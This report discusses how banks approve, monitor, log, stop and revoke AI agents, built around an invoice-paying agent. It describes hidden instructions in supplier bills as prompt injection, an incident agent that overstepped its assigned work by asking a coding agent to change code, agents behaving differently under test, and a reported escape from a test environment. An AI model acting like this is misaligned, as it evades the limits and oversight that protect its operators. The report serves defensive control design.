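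Approval in this product lets colleagues find an agent in searches. Withdrawing approval hides the record again but doesn't by itself stop an agent that is already running. The registry works as a control only if the systems that issue credentials check it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends denying access to any agent or key that isn't in the registry, and regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running.

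### Four questions for the invoice agent

Anthropic's security team asks four questions about each proposed agent, according to Clinton. The invoice agent's answers might look like this.

| Question | Invoice agent |
|---|---|
| What untrusted content does it take in? | Bills from outside suppliers, any of which could contain hidden instructions |
| What can it do, and on whose behalf? | Read purchase orders and request payments for the accounts department, from its own account |
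| What is its blast radius? | Lost money and leaked prices, within the limits below |
| What can security staff observe? | Every tool call at the gateway, separately from staff payments |

An agent that reads only the bank's own records can still misjudge what it's allowed to do. The subscription renewal doesn't require an attacker, and no attacker was involved when the agent shared a restricted pay document with a new engineer. Clinton therefore goes too far in saying that an agent has close to zero agent-specific risk, and that the firm should approve it quickly, if it takes in no untrusted content, meaning anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter.

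To answer the third question, Clinton multiplies scope by severity, where scope might be one file or the whole organisation. OpenAI starts with the agent's reachable surface, which is everything the agent can access, change or contact. OpenAI then compares this with the blast radius and the maximum completed effect, its term for the most consequential outcome the agent can complete before an independent decision.

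The invoice agent can reach every purchase order, the supplier register and the payment system. Suppose the gateway allows only payments that settle approved bills and go to account numbers in the register, and the payment system caps the agent's payments at 50,000 euros a day. The maximum completed effect is then 50,000 euros of payments in one day. The bank would owe most of that money anyway, but it could lose all of it if a fraudster had got false bills approved and a false supplier registered.

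The cap doesn't stop the agent from leaking prices it has read in purchase orders, so the bank should let it read only the orders that match the bills it is processing.

### Choosing a tier

The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends classifying an agent's actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. A bank could use this classification to sort its agents into three tiers, placing each agent according to its most dangerous action.

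| Tier | Typical agent | Approval | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Searches the staff handbook and changes nothing | Automatic checks and a registry entry | 12 months |
| Medium | Updates internal records that staff can restore | Security office reviews the builder's tests | 6 months |
| High | Moves money, changes access rights or sends confidential data outside | Security office runs its own tests, and a senior manager accepts the risk | 3 months |

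The invoice agent belongs in the high tier because it reads documents that outsiders write and the bank may not be able to recover a payment.

The bank should set the agent's tier as if its controls might fail, because the tier determines how thoroughly the bank tests them. If builders could claim a lower tier because of untested controls, those controls would get a lighter review. The agent's builders might argue that the daily cap and the check on approved bills reduce the risk to medium, and OpenAI does advise firms to prioritise agents by effective blast radius, which takes controls into account. The bank should take these controls into account when it decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to approve the agent.

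The Australian Cyber Security Centre goes further and says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A bank that followed this strictly wouldn't let the invoice agent pay anything, though the agent could still match bills to purchase orders and prepare payments for a clerk to release.

Before any release, the security office should test the agent with the subscription renewal, a run of payments just under the limit, and a bill that contains a false account number. The model might ignore the false account number, which would leave the gateway's check untested, so the bank should also send the bad payment request directly to the gateway. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that agents may behave differently during tests, which is another reason to test the controls separately from the model.

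Clinton says Anthropic's default is to enable an agent for a small group, review records of its actions and then expand access. The bank might first have a clerk release every payment, then let the agent pay ten established suppliers up to 1,000 euros each, and only later allow the full 10,000. Before each step, OpenAI would have the bank document how the agent could fail or be misused, what can influence its decisions and which actions need approval. If the results are poor, the bank should be as ready to reduce the agent's authority as it was to increase it.

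### Collective approval at Lloyds Banking Group

Lloyds Banking Group, one of the UK's largest banks, shares approval of agents among several specialists. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* reports on a talk given on 4 June 2026 by Manija Poulatova, the bank's director of security engineering and operations, and Kirsty Montignani, its head of security data and AI. Lloyds started with uses it considers valuable and low-risk, in investments, pensions and customer support. The risk depends on what the agent does, since an agent that explains a pension can do less harm than one that transfers it.

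Lloyds keeps its agents in an internal marketplace, which Montignani described as "a single pane of glass for all agents". Teams can build agents for it on Envoy, a platform Lloyds built with Google Cloud and launched in May 2026. The bank's announcement, carried in Financial IT's *Lloyds Banking Group Unveils Envoy* (2026), says Envoy supplies templates, checks agents for safety and risk before wider use, and keeps an audit trail. Teams can then publish their agents for others to find and reuse.

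Infosecurity Europe, which organised the event, presents the marketplace as a way to combat unauthorised AI. That is plausible, because builders who register an agent get benefits such as templates and agents that other teams have built. But approval for one team shouldn't automatically cover another. If the legal department reused the invoice agent to pay outside lawyers, the same software would read confidential case details and act for different people.

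Lloyds forms a team with the skills each use case needs, instead of sending the agent through separate security and compliance reviews. Specialists in fraud, technology, data and risk developed one agent that helps staff detect fraud during customer calls, according to Scottish Financial News' *Bank of Scotland deploys agentic AI to shield customers from fraud*. No use case goes live until all its accountable owners are satisfied with how the team has managed the risks.

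This arrangement brings security staff in while the design is still easy to change, and each owner can hold up a release. But security specialists who helped design an agent may be slow to find fault with it, and when several people approve a release, each may assume another checked the difficult part. A bank covered by DORA could keep the mixed team but would need someone independent of the request and its implementation to approve security settings. The public accounts don't include the number of agents Lloyds has turned down, so readers can't tell from them how strict the process is.

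Lloyds hasn't settled how to identify its agents. Poulatova called identity the biggest question about agents and said it was "really hard to answer". For now the bank is phasing in the identity tools built into its various cloud services while the industry agrees on standards. Lloyds wants identities that let it analyse an agent's behaviour and shut the agent down if it misbehaves.

Using several suppliers makes it harder to tell whether a running agent is the one security staff approved. Envoy runs on Google Cloud, while Microsoft says Lloyds is also deploying Microsoft's Agent 365 and Entra across the company. If the two systems named agents differently, security staff would have to match both sets of names to those in the marketplace.

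Lloyds also requires a valid signature on a tool every time an agent calls it, and doesn't let agents create tools. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the bank has hundreds of agent projects, too many for human testers, so it is experimenting with automated attacks to test them. Montignani said the bank had seen evidence of agent hijack, in which an attacker takes control of an agent. She gave no details, but reviewers can't assume that every agent they approve will keep following its builder's instructions.

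### A new model with old permissions

An agent can also start behaving differently after approval without an attack or any change to its permissions, as the Anthropic agent did when it began asking for code fixes in November 2025. Clinton explains that Anthropic had built it to handle the routine work of a security incident. It could read production logs, open and run a Slack channel, and draft a report for the post-incident review.

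Anthropic had put the agent through its four questions:

- The agent read no untrusted content, because the logs and Slack messages came from inside the company.
- It could read widely but write only new documents and Slack messages. It couldn't edit, delete or change permissions.
- The worst outcome the reviewers could construct was that some mildly sensitive log lines would appear in a restricted channel.
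- Every action went to the company's security monitoring system.

Anthropic then replaced Claude Opus 4 with Claude Opus 4.5. Staff later read the agent's reasoning from the incident that followed. The agent had noted that its assigned work was finished and that no human had arrived, then considered fixing the problem itself. It had no access to the code, so it used Slack to ask a coding agent that did.

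Human review of the fix was one of several existing controls that limited the change. The first agent couldn't edit code, the coding agent could only propose a fix, and the conversation took place in a channel that staff could read. Clinton concludes that the worst result would have been a proposed code change containing a line from the production logs.

He presents this as evidence that limits on access work even when a model does something unexpected. It is, but it also shows a gap in the original assessment, which treated a Slack message as a harmless kind of writing even though it can set another agent to work. If the coding agent had been able to release its own changes, the incident agent could have altered production without any new permission. The bank's assessment of an agent's reach should include the other agents that will act on its messages.

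The answer about untrusted content is also doubtful. Production logs often record text that outsiders typed, such as the user name in a failed login, so an attacker could plausibly write part of a log unless the company removed that text first.

Anthropic has since made these requests between agents a regular part of its incident response. At the bank, that change would need a new approval, and the registry would have to list the coding agent as one of the incident agent's tools.

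### Why approval expires

Approval should cover one version of an agent for a limited time, because the assessment behind it can become wrong even if the builders don't change the agent. In a scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, a firm gives a procurement agent broad access and checks its permissions only at first deployment. Other agents come to rely on its outputs, and an attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow gains all of the agent's access.

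Some changes should trigger a review before the approval expires.

| Change | Example for the invoice agent | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The builder switches to a newer version | Repeat all tests and the limited release |
| Tools | A purchasing connector gains an action that creates orders | Block the new action until the security office has assessed it |
| Data | The agent gains access to supplier contracts | Reassess hidden instructions and possible leaks |
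| Prompt | The builder adds "keep essential services running" | Repeat automatic tests, with a full review if the purpose has changed |
| Autonomy | A clerk no longer releases each payment | Reassess the tier and the largest effect the agent can complete |

OpenAI would also review a change of execution environment, such as a move from an isolated server to an employee's laptop. It points out that an outside supplier can change a tool without telling the builders, so a connector that was read-only at approval may later be able to write. A signature that covers the tool's code and description helps, because an altered version will fail the check until someone approves and signs it.

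Builders edit prompts far more often than they change models. Requiring a full review for every edit would encourage them to avoid the process, and most edits matter little if the bank's limits don't depend on the prompt. But adding the instruction to keep essential services running could lead the agent to treat the subscription renewal as part of its job. Automatic tests should include the renewal so that the security office can see whether the agent attempts it more often, even though the gateway still blocks it.

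The expiry date is meant to catch changes that nobody reports, such as an owner leaving the bank. Clinton warns that quarterly reviews of a risk register can't keep up with systems that change faster, and suggests automating the reassessment. Software could compare each running agent with its registry entry every day and alert the owner to any difference. Someone with the authority to accept the new risk would still have to do so.

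### Asking a person to approve each action

Even after approving an agent for release, firms often have a person confirm its most serious actions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says the agent's designers or operators should decide which actions need confirmation, because an agent that chose for itself could misjudge the risk. For the invoice agent, the actions needing confirmation might include any new contract and the first payment to a changed account number.

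When an agent asks permission for everything, users fall into the careless clicking that NIST warns of. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the coding agent's users approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

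An experiment in the same report provides stronger evidence. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since most testers approved the command even after few requests.

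Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943 and let 110 through.

Anthropic ran this study to support a product that uses the classifier in place of most approval requests. The testers worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not harm them, so an accounts clerk responsible for real money might be more careful. Even so, a clerk who has to confirm 300 routine payments a day is unlikely to examine each one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

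Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single actions. They may have rejected many plans because they preferred another approach, so the difference doesn't show that they were better at spotting danger in plans. But a plan gives a reviewer more to judge than a single action does. A bank, for example, could let fixed rules handle routine payments and show a clerk one daily list of unusual ones.

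Each request should also include enough information to make a decision. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, because the name of a familiar service reveals little. The clerk would learn almost nothing about the subscription renewal from "Allow payment system?" A useful request would show the price and supplier, that the payment commits the bank to another year, and that no approved bill exists. The clerk could then pass it to someone with authority to sign contracts.

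### Exceptions to the rules

Some legitimate work won't fit the rules. Suppose the bank is moving offices and expects bills of up to 15,000 euros from one removal company for the next three months, so the invoice agent's builders ask for a higher limit.

The manager responsible for the payments should grant the exception, with the security office's agreement, and neither the builder nor the agent should be able to extend it. OpenAI prefers time-limited grants to permanent increases in authority. The exception could cover payments of up to 15,000 euros to a single supplier and expire after three months, with the manager's name in the registry.

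In Cedar, adding a permit rule isn't enough to create the exception, because the bank's rule forbidding payments above 10,000 euros would override it. The forbid rule also needs an "unless" clause that checks for a current exception, which the gateway can look up in the bank's list. If the exception has expired or the list is unavailable, the check finds no exception and the forbid rule applies again. For a single large bill, having a clerk make the payment would be simpler.

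Exceptions that users grant themselves tend to be much broader. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a request for approval. It also found that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost any program a user or agent writes. Many of these users probably wanted to stop being asked about one routine task.

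Builders who can't find out why a task was blocked, or how to get an exception, may move the work to a tool that the security office can't see. OpenAI says operators should know which limit stopped a task and what evidence would justify an exception. The agent itself should get only a general refusal. For the removal company's bill, the bank could tell the builder through a separate channel that the payment exceeded the 10,000-euro limit, that an exception needs a signed contract and an approved bill, and which manager can grant it. If builders keep asking for the same exception, the security office should review the rule.

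## Recording, stopping and recovering

A security office approves an agent based on a prediction of what it will do. The bank needs records of what the agent did, and a quick way to withdraw its authority if the prediction was wrong.

### What a record should contain

OpenAI says the record of each action should cover at least who started the task, what the agent proposed, how the controls responded and what happened in the end. Suppose the invoice agent follows a hidden instruction and tries to pay 4,200 euros to a fraudster's account. The bank's record might look like this.

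| Field | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the task | The accounts clerk who submitted the bill | Staff login system |
| Agent | Invoice agent, with its approved version | Identity token and registry |
| Proposed action | Pay 4,200 euros to an account ending 0482 | Tool call, as the gateway received it |
| Rule applied | Account must match the supplier register; denied | Policy engine |
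| Human approval | None | Approval system |
| Actual effect | No payment | Payment system |

The record of a payment's effect needs its own source because an "allow" from the policy engine shows only that the bank permitted the payment. The payment system might then reject the request, or pay the money and fail to send a confirmation. OpenAI wants responders to be able to distinguish a blocked attempt from an unauthorised action that took effect. In either case the bank has to find out how the instruction got past its filter, but if the money was paid, it also has to try to get it back.

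All the entries should carry the same task number, so that staff can connect the clerk's request with the payment. This becomes harder when one agent passes work to another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that whoever runs the software coordinating the agents should keep those records consistent. It also calls for developers to log an agent's reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. This kind of reasoning helped Anthropic's staff understand why their incident agent had asked for a code fix. But because the model generates this text, investigators can use it to decide where to look, not as proof of why the agent acted.

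*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites advice that software should create each log entry when the event happens, instead of reconstructing it when the work is complete. If staff stop an agent halfway through a task, it never reaches the point at which the entries would be reconstructed.

### Who can change the records

An agent that can edit its own log can hide what it did, perhaps because it followed a hidden instruction to do so. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. Builders shouldn't be able to change the records either, since they may have to answer for a bad payment, and even an honest builder could delete evidence while clearing out test data. The gateway and the payment system should therefore send their entries directly to a store that neither the agent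 nor its builders can write to. AU-9 in NIST's catalogue is a separate control for protecting audit information.

The store can be append-only, which means it accepts new entries but refuses changes to old ones. It can also use a hash chain, in which each entry has a fingerprint calculated from its own text and the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone changed an amount in entry 50, that entry's fingerprint would no longer match the one used for entry 51. But an administrator who controlled the whole store could recalculate every later fingerprint, or remove the last few entries and leave a valid but shorter chain. To detect this, the bank should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a system run by another team, such as internal audit.

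These methods protect only events that reached the log. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* raises the question of whether a log stays complete under heavy use. The bank can check this by matching each day's payments against the gateway's entries. A payment with no entry would mean that either the log had lost it or the agent had bypassed the gateway.

Records of office agents can be more scattered. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* says that a firm can stream Cowork's tool calls and approval decisions to its own monitoring system, but that this doesn't replace audit logging. When Cowork runs on an employee's computer, the conversation history stays there, and administrators can't manage or delete it centrally. They can retrieve sessions through Anthropic's Compliance API, although Clinton said in July 2026 that the API did not yet capture Cowork activity.

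### The cost of storing prompts

The prompt is often the best evidence of an attack because it contains the text the agent read, but it may also contain a patient's entire medical record. If a hospital copied every prompt into its security log, security staff could read diagnoses they had no reason to see, and an intruder would have a second place to steal them from. Clinton warns that Cowork's stream includes prompt content by default, while Claude Code's includes it only if the firm chooses. He advises firms to settle privacy questions before turning the stream on.

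OpenAI recommends keeping references and details of each decision but as little of the content as possible. For the invoice agent, the log could store each invoice's number and fingerprint, while the PDF stays in the purchasing system under its existing access rules. An investigator could then request the PDF and use the fingerprint to check that nobody had replaced it.

Some evidence would still be missing because the harness may have shortened the text or combined it with other material before the model read it. For high-tier agents, the bank could keep full prompts in a separate store for a limited time that meets any legal minimum, and require a second person's approval to open them.

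### Why stopping an agent leaves its authority in place

Stopping an agent ends its loop, so the model makes no more tool calls. Revoking its authority cancels the credentials that other systems accept. OpenAI treats these as separate operations because a stopped agent may have left a valid token with another service, and cancelling a credential doesn't halt work already under way.

The leftover token is a problem because many tokens are self-contained. Each one carries its permissions, expiry time and the issuer's signature. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), by the security company ERNW, explains that the receiving service checks all of this locally, without contacting the issuer. The service may therefore still accept a token that the issuer has cancelled in its own records.

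Exchanging one token for another can make it harder to cut off an agent's access. Under the internet standard set out in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, the new token has no tight link to the old one, and cancelling the old one doesn't generally cancel the new one. Some products go further. Thales' *OAuth Token Exchange* describes a platform where cancelling a token also cancels every token derived from it. Even then, a service that checks tokens only locally could accept a cancelled one until it expires.

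### Fifteen minutes after the stop

Suppose a fraudster has got a false supplier onto the bank's register and has had five false bills approved. The payments pass the gateway's checks, and the invoice agent sends them to a batch service that makes one payment every five minutes. The agent also gives the service a token, valid until 10:15, which the payment system checks locally.

| Time | Event | Paid to the fraudster |
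|---|---|---|
| 09:55 | The agent hands over five payments of 9,500 euros and the token | 0 |
| 09:57 | The batch service makes the first payment | 9,500 euros |
| 10:00 | Security staff stop the agent | 9,500 euros |
| 10:01 | They revoke the agent's own credential, so it can't obtain new tokens | 9,500 euros |
| 10:02 | Second payment | 19,000 euros |
| 10:07 | Third payment | 28,500 euros |
| 10:12 | Fourth payment | 38,000 euros |
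| 10:15 | The token expires | 38,000 euros |
| 10:17 | The payment system refuses the fifth payment | 38,000 euros |

The bank loses 28,500 euros after stopping the agent, and its 50,000-euro daily cap never blocks a payment. Staff could have prevented this loss at 10:01 by pausing the batch or blocking the agent's payments in the payment system. A five-minute token would also have prevented it, because it would have expired at 10:00. With such short-lived tokens, the service would have to request new ones during a legitimate batch, and the bank could refuse any of those requests.

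Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* says that the company's access tokens last an hour by default, and that shorter lifetimes made services less reliable without eliminating the risk. Its alternative is to notify the receiving service when, for example, an administrator disables an account, so that the service can refuse a token that hasn't expired. Microsoft aims for this to happen almost immediately but warns that it may take up to 15 minutes, the same as the gap in the example. Tokens in these sessions can last up to 28 hours, so if the notification doesn't arrive, a token could keep working until it expires.

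The events that Microsoft lists there concern people's accounts. For software accounts, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) reports that an administrator can mark the account as compromised, which makes Entra revoke its access. This works only if the token is marked as supporting the feature, so a bank would have to check its agents' tokens before relying on it. Parecki's *Global Token Revocation* (2026) proposes a standard request that would cancel all of a user's tokens at once, but it is only a draft.

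### Checking that nothing is still running

Even perfect revocation would not stop the payments if the batch service had already accepted them and no longer needed the agent's token to make them. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a similar case. A controller receives confirmation that a task is cancelled and revokes the token that started it, and the agent's process ends, but a queued message can still turn an earlier reservation into a completed action. According to Zhu and Wang, an earlier paper, *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), demonstrated related failures in the stop controls of agent frameworks, including tasks that kept running after they were cancelled.

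Zhu and Wang propose a "cut" followed by "fences". The cut retires the agent's authority at its source, so that no system can issue new permissions under it. A fence at each system that could carry out an action makes that system refuse anything that depends on the retired authority. Each system also reports what it accepted before its fence went up and what it passed to others. A coordinator checks that every message one system sent matches one that another received, then concludes that the work has ended, that some of it is still live, or that its status is unknown. If a report is missing, the status is unknown, however long the coordinator has waited.

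Fences can also let unrelated work continue. If the batch service also paid the bank's salaries, shutting it down would stop salary payments too, whereas a fence would block only the payments that relied on the invoice agent's authority.

In Zhu and Wang's simulated tests, a late action went through in two runs that relied on cancellation alone and in one that used only a cut. Both runs that combined a cut with a fence blocked it. The tests involved no real outside services, so they show how the failure happens but not how often banks would see it. The method also depends on every system supporting it. If a supplier's system offers no way to inspect or block its queue, the bank can't confirm that the work has ended.

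The bank must also decide what to do with the agent's identity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that if a firm only revokes an agent's session, the agent may keep its registration and its trusted links to other systems, which an attacker could use later, so it recommends removing a compromised identity completely. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates suspended and retired agents from deleted ones, so that their audit records survive. A bank can follow both papers by suspending the agent during the investigation, then removing its credentials and links while keeping its registry entry and logs.

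### From one action to everything

OpenAI advises revoking the narrowest affected authority, since that preserves useful work. The bank could respond at four levels.

| Response | Example | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one action | The invoice agent can no longer request payments | It matches bills and prepares payments for a clerk |
| Disable one connector | No agent can reach the supplier register | Work that doesn't need the register |
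| Withdraw one group's access | The accounts department loses its agents | Other departments' agents |
| Disable everything | No agent can reach any system | Staff and conventional software |

Removing one of an agent's permitted actions suits a known fault in that agent. If staff can't tell which agents an attacker has reached, stopping a wider group is safer, though it will interrupt agents that are working properly.

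Clinton says that a single switch in Claude Cowork's organisation settings disables connectors for every user, including in active sessions. On Enterprise plans, administrators can instead tighten Cowork's limits by group or by connector action and leave the rest of the deployment running. Clinton advises firms to plan all three responses before they need them.

The connector switch doesn't control Cowork's built-in browser or its Chrome extension, which have separate settings. Another switch turns off Cowork itself. Changes to network settings apply only to new sessions, so an administrator who cut off network access during an attack would also have to end any sessions already running.

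Staff need to know in advance who may use each control. Clinton cites a Ponemon Institute finding that organisations take 67 days on average to contain an incident caused by an insider, which is far too slow for an agent. The bank could let one engineer on duty suspend any agent at any hour, and name a few managers who can disable everything. OpenAI would limit automatic responses to narrow steps the firm has approved beforehand. For example, software might suspend the invoice agent after repeated attempts to pay unregistered accounts, but leave a firm-wide stop to a person.

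Once the agent has stopped, the bank has to repair the damage. In the example, it would remove the false supplier, ask the receiving bank to return the 38,000 euros and look for earlier payments to the same account. It should also check other agents that rely on the register. OpenAI recommends writing down in advance what must happen before an agent can resume work. The invoice agent might have to pass a new test with a false supplier, then restart with a clerk releasing each payment.

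### What has to keep running

Stopping the invoice agent delays bills, but stopping an agent that screens payments for fraud forces the bank to choose between holding payments and letting them through unchecked. The bank could fall back on conventional fraud rules and have staff review the largest payments. If a loan agent were stopped, staff would need to know which checks it had finished on each application, and might have to repeat any it ran after the fault began.

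The backup must not have the same fault as the agent it replaces. A second agent that used the same model and supplier register might make the same mistake, and a firm-wide stop would disable it too. Staff are a more independent backup but have less capacity. If the agent handled 600 bills a day and each clerk could handle 60, three clerks would leave 420 bills unpaid on the first day, so the bank should decide beforehand which bills to pay first.

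OpenAI recommends response drills before a firm gives agents broad autonomy, including drills for a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data. A bank could stop the invoice agent halfway through a batch in a test environment and time how long payments keep going out. In the example above, that would be 12 minutes, even though the agent stopped at once. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) quotes Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, who says tests must cover "the full execution path, including the unexpected paths". In this drill, that includes the batch service's queue.

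Clerks should then take over the unfinished bills. If the log shows a payment request but no result, they could pay the same supplier twice. The bank could also switch the real agent off for an afternoon to check whether clerks still have the access and experience to do the work by hand, which a test environment won't show.

### US banks since July 2026

Reuters reported in November 2026, in a story carried by the Hindustan Times, that several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening control of their own agents. They were responding to a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Reuters based its account of the banks' controls on unnamed sources, and some details come from only one of them.

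| What banks are doing | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|
| Limiting agents' access, for example by separating them from critical systems | Four |
| Reviewing kill switches that disconnect an agent and identify processes it created | Four |
| Restricting credentials and isolating test environments from daily operations | Two |
| Limiting how long agents can work, and keeping passwords and records out of their reach | One |
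| Testing backup processes for loans, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews | One |

Three sources said that some of the access controls already existed and that banks had since tested, reinforced or extended them. cash.ch's *Insider*, a German version of the story, says that many banks had such restrictions before the incident. The sources said no bank had been affected by an incident of this kind. The story doesn't name the banks that changed their controls or give their test results, so it is better evidence of what worries security staff than of how well their banks are protected.

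Naresh Raheja, a risk specialist who used to work at the OCC, told Reuters that banks were putting much more emphasis on monitoring agents after deployment, because agents can behave in ways that testing didn't reveal. Peter Chapman, chief technology officer at Grasshopper Bank, says in American Banker's *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks* that his bank wants "clear forensic capability" over its models' actions.

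Regulatory scrutiny may also have prompted the changes. The Standard's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, another Reuters story based on unnamed sources, reports that OCC and Federal Reserve examiners were asking banks about kill switches, contingency plans and who had authority to intervene. The Daily Record (2026) carried that story on 12 June, a month before the July incident.

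## How much to centralise, and what it costs

Rules, reviews, logs and drills take staff time, and a bank has to decide which teams do the work. The security office could write and enforce every rule itself (central control). It could set minimum rules and place security engineers in product teams to adapt them (embedded engineers). Or builders could be responsible for the controls on their agents while the security office inspects the results (builder ownership).

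### What each arrangement assumes

| | Central control | Embedded engineers | Builder ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Security staff can learn enough about every task | One engineer can understand both the task and the firm's rules | Builders know as much about attacks as about the task |
| Speed | The office can keep up with requests | The firm has enough engineers for its teams | Inspectors find mistakes before these do much harm |
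| Incentives | The office takes a late release as seriously as an incident | The engineer can resist the team's deadlines | Builders will restrict an agent they want to release |

Under the rule that every payment must settle an approved bill, the agent can't pay a deposit to a supplier that wants one before sending a bill. An accounts developer probably knows that some suppliers do this, while a security engineer might learn it only after the rule had blocked several deposits. But if the developer exempted deposits, the agent could label the subscription renewal a deposit and pay it.

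Senior staff may not know enough about controls either. EY (2025) asked top executives to identify the right controls for five AI risks, and on average only 12% answered correctly. Chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%. These executives might have to settle a dispute between a builder and the security office, even though they wouldn't write the rules.

Embedded engineers, like builders who add their own rules, should be able to tighten the minimum rules but not loosen them. Like the mixed teams at Lloyds, they may also be slow to find fault with an agent they helped design. The security office should therefore review their performance, even though they sit with the product team.

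An EU bank can't adopt builder ownership in full, because someone independent has to approve changes to its security settings.

### JPMorganChase

Pat Opet, the CISO of JPMorganChase, the largest US bank, placed security architects and engineers in development teams before the bank wrote publicly about securing agents. These staff built the safety controls for new generative AI tools and cloud platforms. Kell (2024) describes this "federated" approach in *JPMorgan CISO says three trends play a role in how he protects*.

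The bank also had protections that didn't depend on those teams. If an employee clicked a malicious link in an email, the web page opened in an isolated container, which kept malware off the employee's computer. A central payment limit works on the same principle. Kell doesn't report who appraised the embedded engineers or whether a development team could overrule them, so it's hard to judge how independent they were.

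JPMorganChase's *Securing the next generation of AI agents* (March 2026) recommends lighter guardrails for confined agents that can only read. Agents that process untrusted input, see sensitive data and can act outside the firm need continuous enforcement while they run. The invoice agent does all three, because it reads suppliers' bills, sees confidential prices and sends money out of the bank.

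A firm could use this test to decide how much to centralise. It might let a team own the controls on an agent that searches the staff handbook, and keep the payment rules with the security office. JPMorganChase wants controls at the point of execution and tamper-evident records, but doesn't specify who should write the rules.

The bank also warns about actions that are each authorised but cause harm in combination. This is a problem when teams are responsible for the agents they build, because the combination may involve more than one team. If one team's agent reads contracts and passes information to another team's agent, which emails suppliers, each team could reasonably rate its own agent as low-risk. Someone who can see both agents has to notice that contract information could leak to suppliers.

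At an internal event in June, JPMorganChase's technology strategy team argued that agents' autonomy and the controls on them must grow together (JPMorganChase, *Innovation for business impact*, 2026). Allison Beer, an executive at the bank, spoke of the "democratization of innovation", in which employees other than engineers help develop new ideas. If those employees also build agents, embedding security engineers becomes harder, because a firm can place one in each development team but not in every department.

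Security concerns have delayed some of JPMorgan's agents. Derek Waldron, the bank's chief analytics officer, told CNBC that agents could now run for an hour or two instead of two or three minutes, but that they weren't yet ready for corporate use because of security. He still expected the bank to have them in 2026. This account comes from *JPMorgan Plans Long-Running AI Agents for Real Enterprise Workflows*, a second-hand AI News article written with help from ChatGPT.

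Waldron's remarks don't show that central review is slow, because he didn't mention a review queue and the products may not have been secure enough. He did give some idea of what a delay might cost, crediting a 20% rise in gross sales to existing AI tools, which screen markets and client positions overnight for private bankers. That is the bank's own figure, and AI News gives no comparison with bankers who lacked the tools.

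### The case for builder ownership

Arthur's *First-Line Governance* (2026) argues for moving control towards the people who build the agents. Arthur sells software for governing agents, and the paper gives no data to support its argument.

Arthur argues mainly that an agent's risks appear while it runs, and that its developers deal with them every day. They see it refuse requests it should have handled or reach systems it should never have touched. If they build the controls along with the agent, they can fix a problem without explaining it to another department. For example, if a supplier changed the layout of its bills, the invoice agent's developers could adjust their checks the same afternoon. Arthur also says that developers increasingly refuse to release an agent without guardrails. If so, their interests conflict with those of security teams less than people assume.

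Even so, a developer who wants guardrails may not want strict ones. Raising the payment limit from 10,000 to 20,000 euros would end the accounts department's complaints at once, while any extra fraud it allowed might never happen. The security office has the opposite bias, since executives are more likely to blame it for a theft than for a useful agent that nobody released.

Separate controls also produce uneven rules. Suppose 40 teams each write their own agent's check on suppliers' account numbers, and each has a 95% chance of getting it right. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all 40 checks are right is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. A fraudster who can try several agents needs only one faulty check. A single central check of the same quality has a 95% chance of being right, but a mistake in it would affect all 40 agents at once. On average, two agents would have a faulty check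 either way. Central control therefore makes failures rarer but larger, which is a good reason to introduce central rules in stages.

Auditing 40 checks would also take longer. If the checks are in the agents' own code, internal auditors have to find and read 40 programs, perhaps in several programming languages, and look again after each release. With a shared gateway, they can read one set of rules and test whether any agent can bypass the gateway.

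Arthur accepts part of this criticism. It warns that controls owned entirely by separate teams leave the firm without an overall view, tie each team to one cloud or framework, and let standards diverge. It recommends a central control plane with policies that teams can customise, which it also sells. Builders could still write checks for their own tasks, but the firm would have to decide which central limits they could not change.

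### Inspection after release

Builder ownership depends on good inspection, because builders can release an agent before anyone else has examined it. If inspectors visit every 13 weeks, a mistake that arises at a random time will last six and a half weeks on average before they can find it. The invoice agent could make thousands of payments in that time.

UK financial firms appear to be better at checking AI before release than afterwards. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed 196 respondents for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), firms widely reported human approval, reviews before deployment and checks on suppliers, but far fewer reported ongoing monitoring, tests for data leaks and periodic reviews.

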